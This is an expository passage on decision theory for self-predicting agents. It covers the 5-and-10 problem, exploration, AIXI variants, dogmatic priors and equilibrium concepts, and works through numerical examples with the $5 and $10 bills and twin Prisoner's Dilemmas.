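In the discussion of that post, a commenter called exploration a hack and argued that a good decision theory shouldn't need a trembling hand, but should work with the uncertainty an agent naturally has before it finishes thinking, when it might still find a good argument for any option. Another commenter asked why, then, nearly every algorithm for choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts tries options that look inferior. The reply was that a gambler with many rounds ahead explores to gain information for later rounds, which differs from exploring in a single round only to make the agent's estimates well defined.

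An agent that will face the same choice again can try the $10 to learn what it pays, and can weigh the cost of that against the benefit in later rounds. When there are no later rounds, forcing the action only keeps a formula from becoming undefined.

Demski's later post *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021) proposes an approach that needs neither the chicken rule nor forced exploration. The agent keeps its action counterfactuals separate from its conditional probabilities. If it predicts that an action will have some result and then takes the action, it can see whether the result follows, so experience can refute the prediction. Demski argues that the agent should also learn to make its counterfactuals agree with its conditional probabilities, because a bookmaker could otherwise offer it a series of bets on which it is sure to lose. But the two don't have to agree inside a hypothetical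 argument.

An agent that chooses by counterfactual estimates, which can differ from its conditional expectations, avoids the Löbian proof at the bridge. Suppose there is a proof that crossing brings −10. The agent's conditional expectation for crossing falls to −10, but its counterfactual estimate can stay at 10, perhaps because it has crossed many similar bridges. It would then cross anyway, for a good reason, and the bridge would hold. A proof that crossing is bad would therefore not make crossing bad, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply. Without such a proof, the conditional expectation also stays at 10, and the two numbers never differ.

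Casper's answer to Troll Bridge also lets an action counterfactual disagree with what the agent can prove. Demski adds that the agent's estimate comes from experience of actions it chose to take. A troll could still punish any agent whose estimates would ignore a proof. Demski replies that such a troll punishes every way of reasoning except the one that leads the agent never to cross, so the agent no longer has a better option than not crossing.

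When the post appeared, Demski had not constructed an agent that works as proposed, and listed as open questions what rules the estimates should obey and when an agent would learn the right ones. Without forced exploration, the agent tries an unfamiliar action only if it expects to learn something worth the risk. Demski expects any guarantee of learning to need a further assumption, such as that there are no irreversible traps, or at least that the agent is nearly sure there are none.

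## Universal agents that predict their own actions

A universal agent has hypotheses that cover every computable way the world could be, so universal agents show how well an agent can do by relying on its own beliefs, without forced exploration. AIXI has such hypotheses but no beliefs about its own choice. Meulemans and colleagues give a universal agent a single model that predicts the agent's own actions along with everything else.

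### One model for the agent and its surroundings

After a history *h*, the agent's mixture of universes, ρ, gives a probability to each pair of next action and next percept, which splits into two factors:

ρ(*a*, *e* | *h*) = ρ(*a* | *h*) × ρ(*e* | *h*, *a*)

The factor ρ(*a* | *h*) is the agent's self-model, and ρ(*e* | *h*, *a*) is its model of the environment. To choose, the agent sets the self-model aside and looks for the policy with the highest value according to the environment part. But the self-model still affects the result, because the agent calculates the environment part with the weights it has after conditioning on the imagined action:

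ρ(*e* | *h*, *a*) = the sum over all λ of *w*(λ | *h*, *a*) × λ(*e* | *h*, *a*)

Conditioning on an action *a* multiplies each universe's weight by λ(*a* | *h*) / ρ(*a* | *h*), a factor the do(*a*) rule leaves out. When the percept *e* arrives, the agent multiplies each weight again by λ(*e* | *h*, *a*) / ρ(*e* | *h*, *a*). Meulemans and colleagues describe such an agent as acting as if its actions decided which universe it lives in. When it imagines taking the $10, it drops every universe in which it always takes the $5.

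The first update divides by ρ(*a* | *h*), so it is undefined for any action that the self-model gives probability zero. The *grain of uncertainty* condition prevents this by requiring ρ to give every finite history a probability above zero. Including one universe that produces actions and percepts at random is enough to satisfy the condition.

Like Hoang's similar condition, this guarantees a value for the $10, but not a sensible one. Suppose that the agent takes the $5 with certainty in every universe except the random one. When it considers taking the $10, only the random universe remains. If that universe pays $0, $1, $5 or $10 with equal probability, the agent values the $10 at $4 and takes the $5. If the designer adds $100 to the list of equally likely payoffs, the agent values the $10 at $23.20 and takes it. Both values depend only on the designer's list of payoffs. In a richer mixture,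 other universes also allow the agent to take the $10, and the value depends mostly on them.

### Agents that aren't among their own hypotheses

The mixture also has to predict the agent itself. An agent that plans over every computable universe is harder to compute than any of those universes, so the one it lives in may not be among them. Wyeth and Hutter studied such an agent, which they call joint AIXI. It predicts the combined sequence of actions and percepts with a universal mixture and then plans ahead as AIXI does. Because its hypotheses don't generate its actions, they asked what it learns in the worst case, when an adversary picks the actions.

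In their very simple test environment, each percept repeats the agent's last action, so action 1 brings a reward of 1 and action 0 brings nothing. They show that for some infinite sequence of actions, joint AIXI's mixture never properly learns this rule, in the sense that the probability it assigns to a run of correct percepts, given the actions, goes to zero as the run gets longer. A predictor that gave each correct percept a probability of 90% would fail in this way, since it would give a run of 100 correct percepts a probability of about 0.003%.

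AIXI can't fail like this because its mixture includes the copying rule as a separate hypothesis. If the rule has a prior weight of one in a thousand, AIXI gives the correct run at least that probability, however long the run gets. The joint mixture includes the rule only within universes that also generate the agent's actions. If no program predicts the actions well, those universes can lose weight to others that fit the actions better and the percepts worse.

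A correction called normalisation partly repairs this. Some programs stop producing output, so the mixture's probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1. If it gives 0.6 to percept 1 and 0.1 to percept 0, normalisation divides both by 0.7, which gives 0.86 and 0.14. Wyeth and Hutter show that a mixture normalised at every step learns any deterministic environment, whatever the actions. They doubt that this extends to environments with chance events, but the question is open. They also don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose a troublesome sequence of actions. The positive result covers only percepts that follow actions the agent takes, so it doesn't help the agent learn the value of a $10 bill that it always leaves behind.

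A *reflective oracle* is a hypothetical device that lets an agent include itself among its hypotheses. It answers questions such as "is this program more than 60% likely to output 1?", even about programs that consult the same oracle. If the probability is exactly 60%, the oracle may answer at random, so a program cannot refute the oracle by doing the opposite of its prediction. A universe with access to the oracle can contain an agent that plans over all such universes, so the usual theorems about Bayesian learning apply to the agent's predictions of itself.

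Wyeth asks what happens if such an agent reads its own source code, which would presumably make it certain of its future decisions. A mixture over these universes never gives any finite history zero probability, so the agent never has to evaluate 0/0. Wyeth leaves open what happens when learning drives an action's probability very close to zero.

### Three universes and two bills

A small example illustrates one answer. Suppose the agent considers three universes, and the $5 bill pays $5 in all of them:

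| Universe | Weight | Chance that the agent takes the $10 in a round | Payoff of the $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0.6 | 0 | The agent never takes it |
| G | 0.1 | 1% | $10 |
| B | 0.3 | 1% | $0 |

The self-model gives taking the $10 a probability of 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.004. When the agent imagines taking it, F's weight falls to zero, G's becomes 0.001 / 0.004 = 25%, and B's becomes 75%. The expected payoff of taking the $10 is therefore $2.50, so an agent that considers only the next payoff takes the $5.

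Each time the agent takes the $5, the weights of G and B both shrink by 1% relative to F, so their ratio stays at 1 to 3. After 1,000 rounds, the chance of taking the $10 has fallen from 0.004 to about 3 in 10 million, but the agent still values the $10 bill at $2.50.

Now suppose the $10 bill is genuine. The agent always takes the $5 and receives $5, exactly as in F. Its mixture therefore meets the *grain of truth* condition, which requires a positive weight on the universe the agent really lives in. Meulemans and colleagues prove that the agent's predictions then converge to the truth. In this case they are accurate from the start. The agent never gives its actual history a probability below 0.6, so its prediction errors over its whole future total less than three quarters of a bit, even though it earns only half of what it could.

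In this example, the value of the $10 doesn't change as its probability falls, but only because the agent takes it equally often in G and B. The outcome changes if these habits differ:

| Chance of taking the $10 in G | Chance of taking the $10 in B | Value of the $10 at the start | After 100 rounds | After 500 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | $2.50 | $2.50 | $2.50 |
| 2% | 1% | $4.00 | $1.95 | $0.04 |
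| 1% | 2% | $1.43 | $3.15 | The agent switched to the $10 after 177 rounds |

In the middle row, the agent takes the $10 more often in the universe where the bill is genuine, as a sensible agent would. So each time it takes the $5, it becomes more confident that the $10 is worthless. An onlooker could reasonably infer this from the habits of someone who had inspected both bills, but this agent has inspected neither and is relying on its own habits. In the bottom row, the same kind of inference happens to help the agent.

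Meulemans and colleagues describe a game in which agents do better, for good reason, when they learn from their own actions. Two identical agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. The agents care only about the current round, and each thinks the other might be its copy.

Suppose each agent initially assigns a 10% probability to the other being its copy, and that an unrelated player would defect ten times in a row with probability 10%. The agents start by defecting. After ten rounds of mutual defection, the odds that the other is a copy rise from 1:9 to 10:9, a probability of about 53%. Cooperating is the better choice once this probability passes one half, so both agents switch and cooperate from then on, though neither had seen the result of cooperating. They reach the right conclusion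 because they are copies, so each one's choice is evidence about the other's.

The switch depends on the prior. If unrelated players had a 20% chance of defecting forever against a defector, the odds that the other agent is a copy could never rise above 5 to 9, and the two agents would go on defecting. Meulemans and colleagues think a preference for simple hypotheses justifies a high starting probability for copies, because it takes less information to describe one agent twice than to describe two different agents.

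### Planning ahead and trusting your later choices

Agents with many rounds ahead of them can value what they would learn from a trial. Suppose the agent that considers F, G and B has *n* rounds left and plans all of them. If it takes the $10 now, there is a 25% chance that it gets $10 and can take the $10 in every later round. Otherwise it gets nothing and goes back to the $5. The trial is worth

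0.25 × 10*n* + 0.75 × 5(*n* − 1) = 6.25*n* − 3.75

dollars, while taking the $5 every time brings 5*n*. The two are equal at three rounds, and the trial is better once four or more remain. With 100 rounds left, the planner expects $621.25 instead of $500, and it takes the $10 straight away.

A one-step planner chooses only its current action and uses its self-model to predict the rest. In both G and B, it takes the $5 in 99 rounds out of 100, so it expects to keep taking the $5 even if the trial shows that the $10 is genuine. With 100 rounds left, it expects about $495 if it takes the $10 now and $499 if it takes the $5. It never takes the $10, however many rounds remain. Its self-model is also wrong, because once it had received $10, G would be the only universe left and it would take the $10 every time.

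The swimmer who stays on the island because they fear they would choose to sink has the same problem. Wyeth credits the example to the pseudonymous researcher Diffractor and uses it to challenge a convergence proof for the agent Self-AIXI.

In *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues designed Self-AIXI to explain why a common machine learning method works. Programs such as MuZero, which learns to play board games and video games, search a few moves ahead and then train themselves to predict the moves the search picks. Self-AIXI likewise learns to predict its own choices and improves on them one step at a time. It keeps one mixture over policies and a separate one over environments. In tests with simplified, computable versions of both agents, Self-AIXI beat AIXI in three environments and matched it in two.

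Ideally, the improvements accumulate. Once the self-model has learned to predict one-step planning, adding another step lets the agent in effect plan two steps ahead, and so on until it plans as AIXI does. This can fail if the agent never reaches the situations in which it would make better choices.

Catt and colleagues exclude such cases with an assumption they call "sensible off-policy". The agent's *shortfall* at any point is the difference between the value of the best possible plan and the value it expects from its self-model. If the agent takes its worst available action instead of its usual one, the expected shortfall must grow by a factor of less than 1/γ, where γ is the agent's discount factor for the next round's rewards. At γ = 0.9, the shortfall must grow by less than about 11%.

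The choice between the two bills violates this limit. Suppose Self-AIXI assigns a 25% probability to the $10 bill being genuine, is almost certain that it will keep taking the $5 bill, and uses γ = 0.9. All values are discounted averages per round.

1. Taking the $10 once and then returning to the $5 is worth 0.1 × 2.50 + 0.9 × 5 = $4.75, so Self-AIXI takes the $5.
2. The best plan is to try the $10 and keep taking it if it pays. This is worth 2.50 + 0.9 × 3.75 = $5.875, so the shortfall after taking the $5 is about $0.875.
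3. If the agent takes the $10, there is a 25% chance that the best plan from then on is worth $10 while the agent expects only $5. The expected shortfall is $1.25.
4. The shortfall has grown by 43%, so the assumption fails.

Wyeth calls the assumption "reasonable off-policy" but objects that it essentially assumes the conclusion. In the island example, before ever jumping in, the agent would have to know that it would swim. Catt and colleagues conjectured that the assumption holds except for some exotic classes of hypotheses. Meulemans and colleagues, whose one-step planner relies on a version of the same assumption, report that it fails for Solomonoff mixtures, which cover all computable hypotheses and give simpler ones more weight. This undermines the conjecture, since the most ambitious version of Self-AIXI that Catt and colleagues discuss uses a mixture over all computable policies.

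Wyeth tried to replace the assumption with a clearer one about self-trust. The new assumption is that, in a deterministic environment, the agent assigns probability at least 1 − δ to the universe made up of the true environment and its own policy. Wyeth's theorem stated that a one-step planner is then close to optimal for small enough δ. Wyeth has since marked the theorem as broken, because the agent can underestimate the value of actions it doesn't take. Wyeth also doubts that the theorem is true as stated.

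The bills are an example of this. If the $10 bill is genuine, F combines the true environment with the agent's policy of always taking the $5. After 1,000 rounds, the agent gives F a probability of 99.997%, so δ is tiny. But when the agent imagines taking the $10, F's weight drops to zero, and the estimated value of that action comes entirely from the hypotheses that made up the other 0.003%. More confidence in F doesn't help, because F doesn't determine a value for taking the $10.

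Wyeth does describe a case in which the agent's estimates for all its actions converge to the right values. In this case, interference with the agent's hardware gives every action some fixed chance of happening whatever the agent chooses, and the oracle-equipped universes include this interference. Wyeth acknowledges that this amounts to free exploration, since the interference makes the agent take the $10 from time to time, as an exploration rule would.

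Separating the self-model from the environment model makes little difference here. Wyeth shows that with a reflective oracle, Self-AIXI's separate beliefs and the joint beliefs give every history the same probability, up to a constant factor. A separate model can therefore come close to learning that the agent's choices and its surroundings are connected, and a joint model can learn that they aren't. But the constant may be large, so the two agents can value an action very differently when they have little evidence about it.

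Planning further ahead is a more direct remedy. Meulemans and colleagues prove, without any assumption about the agent's shortfall, that as its planning depth grows without limit, the agent approaches the best policy according to its own beliefs. In the bill example with γ = 0.9, planning four rounds ahead is enough for the agent to try the $10.

The *reflective universal inductor* is a proposed alternative to the reflective oracle that answers questions about the agent's own mixture. It ignores programs that never finish, whereas a reflective oracle can assign them arbitrary outputs. However, an agent can ask it only a limited number of questions before each action, so the agent can't plan over an infinite future. Such agents have to rely on their self-models beyond some depth, so a growing planning depth matters most for them.

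### A prior that keeps AIXI in line

The theorem about growing planning depth guarantees only the best policy according to the agent's beliefs. If those beliefs are bad enough, even an agent that plans its whole future and never predicts itself will avoid the $10. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, construct such beliefs for AIXI and call them the dogmatic prior.

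Leike and Hutter start with any computable policy, such as "always take the $5", and an ordinary universal mixture. They then define an environment that behaves exactly like the mixture as long as the agent follows the policy. If the agent ever deviates, it receives no reward from then on, which they call going to hell. The new prior gives most of its weight to this environment and a small amount, set by a number ε, to the ordinary mixture.

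While the agent follows the policy, both parts of the prior give every percept the same probability, so their relative weights never change. Hell's weight stays at 1/(1 + ε), and the ordinary mixture's weight stays at ε/(1 + ε). Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so deviating is worth at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. AIXI therefore follows the policy if it expects the policy to earn more than ε.

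If the $10 bill gives a reward of 1, the $5 bill gives 0.5. When ε is 0.1, AIXI is 91% sure that touching the $10 leads to no reward ever again, so trying it is worth at most 91 cents a round, compared with $5 a round for the usual bill. A longer planning horizon never makes the trial worthwhile, because the possible loss grows with the horizon too. Four rounds are enough for the planner with G and B because it risks only one round's $5.

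AIXI keeps taking the $5 only if it has an extreme fear of taking the $10. If a failed trial would lose it only one round, a 25% chance that the $10 bill is genuine would be enough to make it try the bill. A one-step planner that predicts itself keeps taking the $5 at that same 25%, because it doesn't expect to use what it learns.

A universal prior depends on the programming language in which it measures simplicity, and any dogmatic prior corresponds to some language in which the threatening environment is very short to describe. For prediction alone, the choice of language changes the number of errors by at most a constant, so it matters little in the long run. Leike and Hutter show that AIXI has no such guarantee, because it learns the value only of what it does. Nobody has found a principled way to pick the right language, so the dogmatic prior is hard to dismiss as contrived.

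Meulemans and colleagues extend the point to groups of agents and to agents that predict themselves. For any true environment and any deterministic policies, they show that there are beliefs under which every agent is doing its best and no observation ever contradicts those beliefs. (In this exact limit, the agent also needs some way of defining values for actions of probability zero.)

The problem is milder when agents know their payoffs. According to Meulemans and colleagues, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied repeated games in which players don't model themselves, know their own payoff tables and see every move. A player can still be wrong about how opponents would answer an untried move, but the resulting play matches some Nash equilibrium, in which each player responds as well as possible to what the others actually do. This guarantee fails when players must learn their rewards from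 experience, because a player may then fear a disaster that a known payoff table would rule out.

### Exploring with a joint model

To correct such pessimistic beliefs, Leike and Hutter point to agents with an added exploration component and to optimistic agents, which lean towards more favourable hypotheses. An optimistic agent that acted as if it were in G would take the $10 immediately and find out what that action pays.

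Another option is Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one hypothesis at random, with probability given by that hypothesis's current weight, and does what would be best if it were true. Meulemans and colleagues suggest adapting such methods to agents that predict themselves, but leave this to future work.

A variant of the three universes shows why the method needs adapting. Suppose the weights stay the same, but in G and B the agent takes the $10 half the time. Each round, the agent draws a universe, then takes the $10 if it drew G and the $5 otherwise. It has a 10% chance of drawing G in the first round. Each time it takes the $5, G and B lose half their weight relative to F, so the chance falls to about 6% in the second round and 4% in the third. The agent has only about a 22% chance of ever trying the $10. Although the draws are random, the agent treats each refusal of the $10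 as evidence that it is the kind of agent that refuses, and this soon stops the exploration.

If the agent updated its weights only on percepts, as in the do(*a*) rule, G would stay at 10% and the agent would have a 99.5% chance of trying the $10 within 50 rounds. But it would also lose the inference that let the two copies in the Prisoner's Dilemma start to cooperate.

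## Filling in missing conditionals by a limit

An agent with even the slightest doubt about its choice can calculate an expected value for taking the $10, but an agent certain that it won't take the $10 gets 0/0. One possible repair is to add a little random noise to the certain agent's actions, so that each has a positive probability, and compute the conditional expectations. The agent then uses the limits of these expectations as the noise shrinks to zero. This gives it a value for every action without its ever having to carry out an action forced by the noise.

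Calculus also uses a limit to find the slope of a curve, because the ratio would be 0/0 at the point itself. But when the numerator and denominator both go to 0, their ratio can approach any value. As *x* shrinks to 0, *x*/*x* stays at 1, 7*x*/*x* stays at 7 and *x*²/*x* goes to 0. So using noise to fill in a missing conditional works only if the noise leads to one particular value and that value is correct.

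### Trembling hands

In 1975 the economist Reinhard Selten introduced mistakes whose probability shrinks to zero into game theory, to deal with threats that nobody has to carry out. Suppose Ann can take $5 or let Bob choose whether they each get $10 or both get nothing. If Bob plans to choose nothing and Ann expects this, she takes the $5. Neither gains by changing plans alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. Bob loses no money by planning to choose nothing, because his turn never comes.

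Selten supposed that every player occasionally picks an unintended move, as if their hand had trembled. If Ann leaves the table by mistake once in a thousand games, Bob's plan loses him $10 each time she does, so he does better to choose $10 for both. Ann then expects almost $10 from leaving, and leaves on purpose. A *trembling-hand equilibrium* is a limit of equilibria of these games as the chance of a mistake goes to zero, which rules out the spiteful equilibrium.

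The size of the tremble doesn't matter here because Bob knows the payoff of each of his options, and Ann's tremble doesn't change those payoffs. Selten also assumed that the players tremble independently, so Ann's tremble is no evidence about whether Bob will tremble.

Spohn, who had argued in 1977 that a decision model may not contain probabilities for the acts under choice, later dropped the assumption that players' actions are independent in his *dependency equilibria*. A dependency equilibrium is a joint probability distribution over everybody's actions in which every action with positive probability has the highest conditional expectation for the player who takes it. Take a Prisoner's Dilemma that pays each player 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player 0. Let both cooperate with probability 3/8, both defect with probability 3/8, and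 each of the two mixed outcomes have probability 1/8. A player who cooperates then meets a cooperator three times in four, which is worth 0.75 × 2 = 1.5. A player who defects meets a defector three times in four, which is worth 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 3 = 1.5. The two expectations are equal, so this is a dependency equilibrium, although ordinary game theory allows only mutual defection. If the distribution gives an action probability zero, its conditional expectation has to come from a limit, as in the noise proposal.

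### Conditional completion

Meulemans and colleagues adapt Spohn's idea to agents that learn. While such an agent is learning, the grain of uncertainty gives every action a positive probability. But its policy may be deterministic, and its self-model gets closer and closer to the truth. A model that has learned a deterministic agent perfectly gives all its other actions probability zero. To describe where the learning leads, they need values for exactly those actions, and they get them from a *conditional completion*:

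1. Take a series of models that approaches the agent's final beliefs, in which every model gives every finite history a positive probability.
2. In each model, compute the probability of each percept given the history and the action.
3. Use the limit of these conditional probabilities wherever the final beliefs leave them undefined.

They assume a series for which the limit exists. (If the $10 paid $10 in every odd-numbered model and nothing in every even-numbered one, there would be no limit.)

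Suppose an agent is certain that it takes the $5 and gets $5. Let model number *r* give small probabilities to two other outcomes, with the rest of the probability on the usual one:

| Takes the $10 and gets $10 | Takes the $10 and gets nothing | Completed value of the $10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/*r* | 1/*r*² | $10 |
| 1/*r* | 1/*r* | $5 |
| 1/*r*² | 1/*r* | $0 |

All three series approach the same beliefs, and taking the limit only preserves the proportions already in each series. Other proportions can produce any value between $0 and $10. In the third row, the agent takes the $5, receives $5 as expected and never sees anything that conflicts with its estimate.

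Requiring an action to stay best under every kind of vanishing noise is too strict when the noise can change payoffs, because some series will make another action look better unless the usual one already earns the highest possible reward. Using the agent's own beliefs after one round, two rounds and so on as the series does not settle the matter either. With the universes F, G and B, that series either kept the value of the $10 at $2.50 or drove it towards zero, depending only on the agent's habits in G and B.

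### Two copies and two kinds of slip

In the *Twin Prisoner's Dilemma*, an agent plays a single round against an exact copy of itself and has conclusive proof that the copy runs the same algorithm. Orthodox game theory recommends defecting, since defecting pays one point more whatever the other player does. Evidential decision theory recommends cooperating, since the copy will presumably do the same, and mutual cooperation pays 2 points while mutual defection pays 1.

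Suppose both copies are certain that they will both cooperate. "I defect" then has probability zero, so an agent needs a completion to determine what defecting is worth. Meulemans and colleagues use models in which both copies cooperate with probability 1 − ε and both defect with probability ε. In each of these models, if one copy defects, so does the other. As ε goes to zero, defecting remains worth 1 and cooperating 2, so the agent cooperates.

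If each copy slips independently with probability ε, the other copy almost always cooperates when one defects, so the value of defecting approaches 3 as ε approaches 0. These models also approach certain mutual cooperation, but an agent that uses them would defect. In general, if the other copy cooperates in a share *c* of the cases where the agent defects, defecting is worth 3*c* + 1 × (1 − *c*) = 1 + 2*c*. Cooperating is better when *c* is below one half.

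A real pair of copies could produce an unexpected output in either way. The agent may be unsure what their shared program does, and if the program does something unexpected, both copies are affected. Or a hardware fault may flip the output of only one copy. Suppose the agent assigns probability *u* to the program defecting and otherwise expects it to cooperate, and each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of a fault that flips its output and does no other harm.

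| Chance *u* that the program defects | Other copy cooperates, given that this one defects | Value of defecting | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 1.02 | Cooperate |
| 1 in 1 million | 50% | 2.00 | Indifferent |
| 1 in 100 million | 99% | 2.98 | Defect |

The better the agent knows the shared program, the more likely it is that a defection comes from a fault, and the less evidence the defection gives about the other copy. Removing the uncertainty about the program before the uncertainty about faults therefore leads to the opposite recommendation from removing them in the other order.

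Meulemans and colleagues call a set of policies and beliefs a *subjective embedded equilibrium* if each policy is the best response to its agent's own completed beliefs and those beliefs match what actually happens when the agents follow their policies. Mutual cooperation between the copies is such an equilibrium if their slips are matched, but not if they are independent. If no agent treats its own action as evidence about the others, a subjective embedded equilibrium is also a subjective Nash equilibrium, and in a repeated game some ordinary Nash equilibrium then produces the same behaviour.

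### Known payoffs and learned payoffs

Whether noise can make the $10 bill look worthless depends on what the agent already knows. In the paper's repeated games, each agent knows its own payoff table and sees every move. Its percepts are only the other players' actions, so a completion can fill in nothing else. If a single agent knows that taking the $10 pays $10, no slip can change the payoff, so a completion cannot include a worthless bill or a $100 loss from damaged circuits. This removes the second and third rows of the table of completions.

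The protection covers only the agent's payoffs. An agent that knows the Prisoner's Dilemma table perfectly can still conclude either that its copy would cooperate if the agent defected or that the copy would defect too, because the table doesn't specify how the copy responds to a defection.

In the paper's general setting, the reward is part of the percept, so the agent has to learn it, and it may see only part of what the others do. Here a completion can support any deterministic policy in any environment. The proof mixes three universes:

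ρ*ᵣ* = (1 − ε − ε²) × truth + ε × hell + ε² × random

The mixture has three parts. In the first, the agent follows its policy in the real environment. The second is the hell from Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior, which the agent enters when it first departs from the policy. The third is the random universe, which keeps every history possible. As *r* grows, ε goes to zero and the mixture approaches the truth.

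If an agent's policy is to take the $5, conditioning on taking the $10 rules out the truth, because the agent never takes the $10 there. Hell and the random universe remain, in the ratio 1 to ε. If the random universe again pays $4 on average, taking the $10 is worth about 36 cents at ε = 0.1, 4 cents at ε = 0.01, and nothing in the limit. If the random universe had weight ε and hell had weight ε², the limit would be $4. The same construction also supports burning both bills as a best response, because burning them earns nothing and ties with every alternative, which earns nothing in hell.

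Whether the agent has a self-model makes no difference in the general setting. Meulemans and colleagues describe an agent that updates only on percepts and takes seriously an environment in which the other player's move copies its own. Playing against its twin in repeated rounds, it can learn to cooperate as the self-predicting agents do. It cooperates because it believes its move causes the twin's, which is false, but nothing it sees can refute this belief. They argue that a simplicity prior gives a self-predicting agent better grounds for expecting a copy than this agent has for believing in the copying environment.

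### A distribution that everyone shares

Subjective beliefs also let two agents rely on noise that can't exist together. Meulemans and colleagues give a game with actions A, B and C, in which both players choose A and get 2 each:

| | Second player: A | Second player: B | Second player: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First player: A | 2, 2 | 0, 7 | 0, 7 |
| First player: B | 7, 0 | 6, 1 | 1, 6 |
| First player: C | 7, 0 | 1, 6 | 6, 1 |

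The first player believes that if they chose B, the second would choose C, and that if they chose C, the second would choose B. The second player believes that if they chose B or C, the first would choose the same letter. Each therefore expects a payoff of 1 from leaving A and stays with it. These beliefs are consistent with everything that happens, and the players know their payoffs.

No single distribution of slips can support both beliefs. Whenever anyone leaves A, the players who leave collect 7 in total, so a player who leaves gets at least 3.5 on average across the slips. At least one player must have a slip that pays more than 2, and that player should make the move deliberately.

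The paper's *embedded equilibrium* rules out such cases by giving all the agents one distribution *q* over the universes that could exist. It builds the models by mixing:

*pᵣ* = (1 − ε) × truth + ε × *q*

The limit takes an action's consequences from the true universe if the action has positive probability there, and from *q* otherwise. How fast ε shrinks no longer matters, because the make-up of the noise is fixed in advance. In the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, if *q* gives 45% to each of the two matching outcomes and 5% to each mismatch, defecting is worth 1.2 and the copies cooperate. If the figures are swapped, defecting is worth 2.8.

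Ordinary Nash equilibria are a special case in which *q* holds the other players' policies fixed. Mutual cooperation is possible only because *q* may let the other player's action change along with the agent's. In a correlated equilibrium, an older concept, players receive private, related messages before they act. A player who ignores their message still expects the others to follow theirs, so mutual cooperation isn't a correlated equilibrium.

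So the result depends on where *q* comes from. Meulemans and colleagues suggest it could come from nature, as with genetic kinship, or from an outside designer, as when a training set-up makes an agent play against itself. The designer's case is clearer, because someone who installs the same program on two machines knows that changing the program would affect both, and can choose *q* to reflect that.

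The kinship case is harder. Data on relatives who behave unusually might show how often their kin do the same, but like the records of right-turning robots, these data may not apply when an agent deliberately departs from its usual behavior.

A third source is the agents' prior. Meulemans and colleagues prove that if all the agents in a repeated game start with the same mixture of universes, and that mixture gives some weight to the true one, their behaviour eventually comes close to an approximate embedded equilibrium. The shared mixture then serves as *q*. This explains why the agents agree, but their *q* is only as justified as the prior, and justifying the prior by its simplicity depends on the language used to measure simplicity.

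Sharing *q* doesn't help a single agent choosing between the $5 and the $10. If the agent has to learn its rewards, *q* can give nearly all its weight to the true universe and to universes in which the $10 pays nothing. Taking the $5 is then an embedded equilibrium. The definition stops agents from contradicting one another about untaken actions, which is no restriction when there is only one agent.

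### Is the noise always there anyway?

The reply that a real agent is never quite certain of its action can also be stated in terms of limits. If every physical machine is a little noisy, a perfectly certain agent is only the limit of real agents, and the problem seems not to arise for any of them.

*EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* makes the best case for this. It points out that the equilibrium in which an evidential agent takes the $5 is "extremely unstable", because the agent's conditional estimates become perfect as soon as it gives any probability to taking the $10. The post uses this to design a variant of evidential decision theory that always takes the $10. The variant relies on conditional oracles, which are related to reflective oracles.

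The instability is real when the estimates match what happens after a slip, and a slip earns the full $10. But the agent that valued the bill at −$98.90 also gave taking the $10 a positive probability. *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* has the same reservation: it treats conditioning on an action as the more accurate estimate of what the agent can expect to get, but warns that the result may be nonsense if the agent almost certainly doesn't take the action.

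Relying on physical noise has the same weakness as Hoang's condition, since conditioning on a departure from the program means conditioning on a fault. An agent that checks its circuits and finds them sound gets 0/0 again, like the agent in *An environment for studying counterfactuals* that learns it isn't exploring.

A designer can choose better noise. Let the agent's hand slip equally often whatever the state of the world, and let nothing else ever make it take the $10. The slip then carries no information about the circuits, and the limit gives the $10 the same value as the do(*a*) rule. But it carries no information about a twin either, so the agent defects. To get $10 from the bills and 2 from the twin, the designer needs a different slip, one that changes the output of the program both copies run and leaves everything else alone. Take an agent that usually takes the $5 and cooperates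 with its twin:

| What makes the agent act differently | Value of taking the $10 | Value of defecting against the twin | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fault that damages its circuits and costs it $100 | −$100 | −$100 | Takes the $5 and cooperates |
| A harmless slip in one copy only | $10 | $3 | Takes the $10 and defects |
| A different output from the shared program | $10 | $1 | Takes the $10 and cooperates |

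The agent in the first row cooperates only because it treats defecting as a symptom of damage. If it had usually defected, the same reasoning would have discouraged it from cooperating.

The third row requires the designer to know which parts of the world depend on the program's output and what would happen if a deterministic program returned something it doesn't return. That is the action counterfactual the limit was supposed to supply. The counterfactual is easy to write down for two bills on a table, but then the designer could have given the agent the value of taking the $10 directly.
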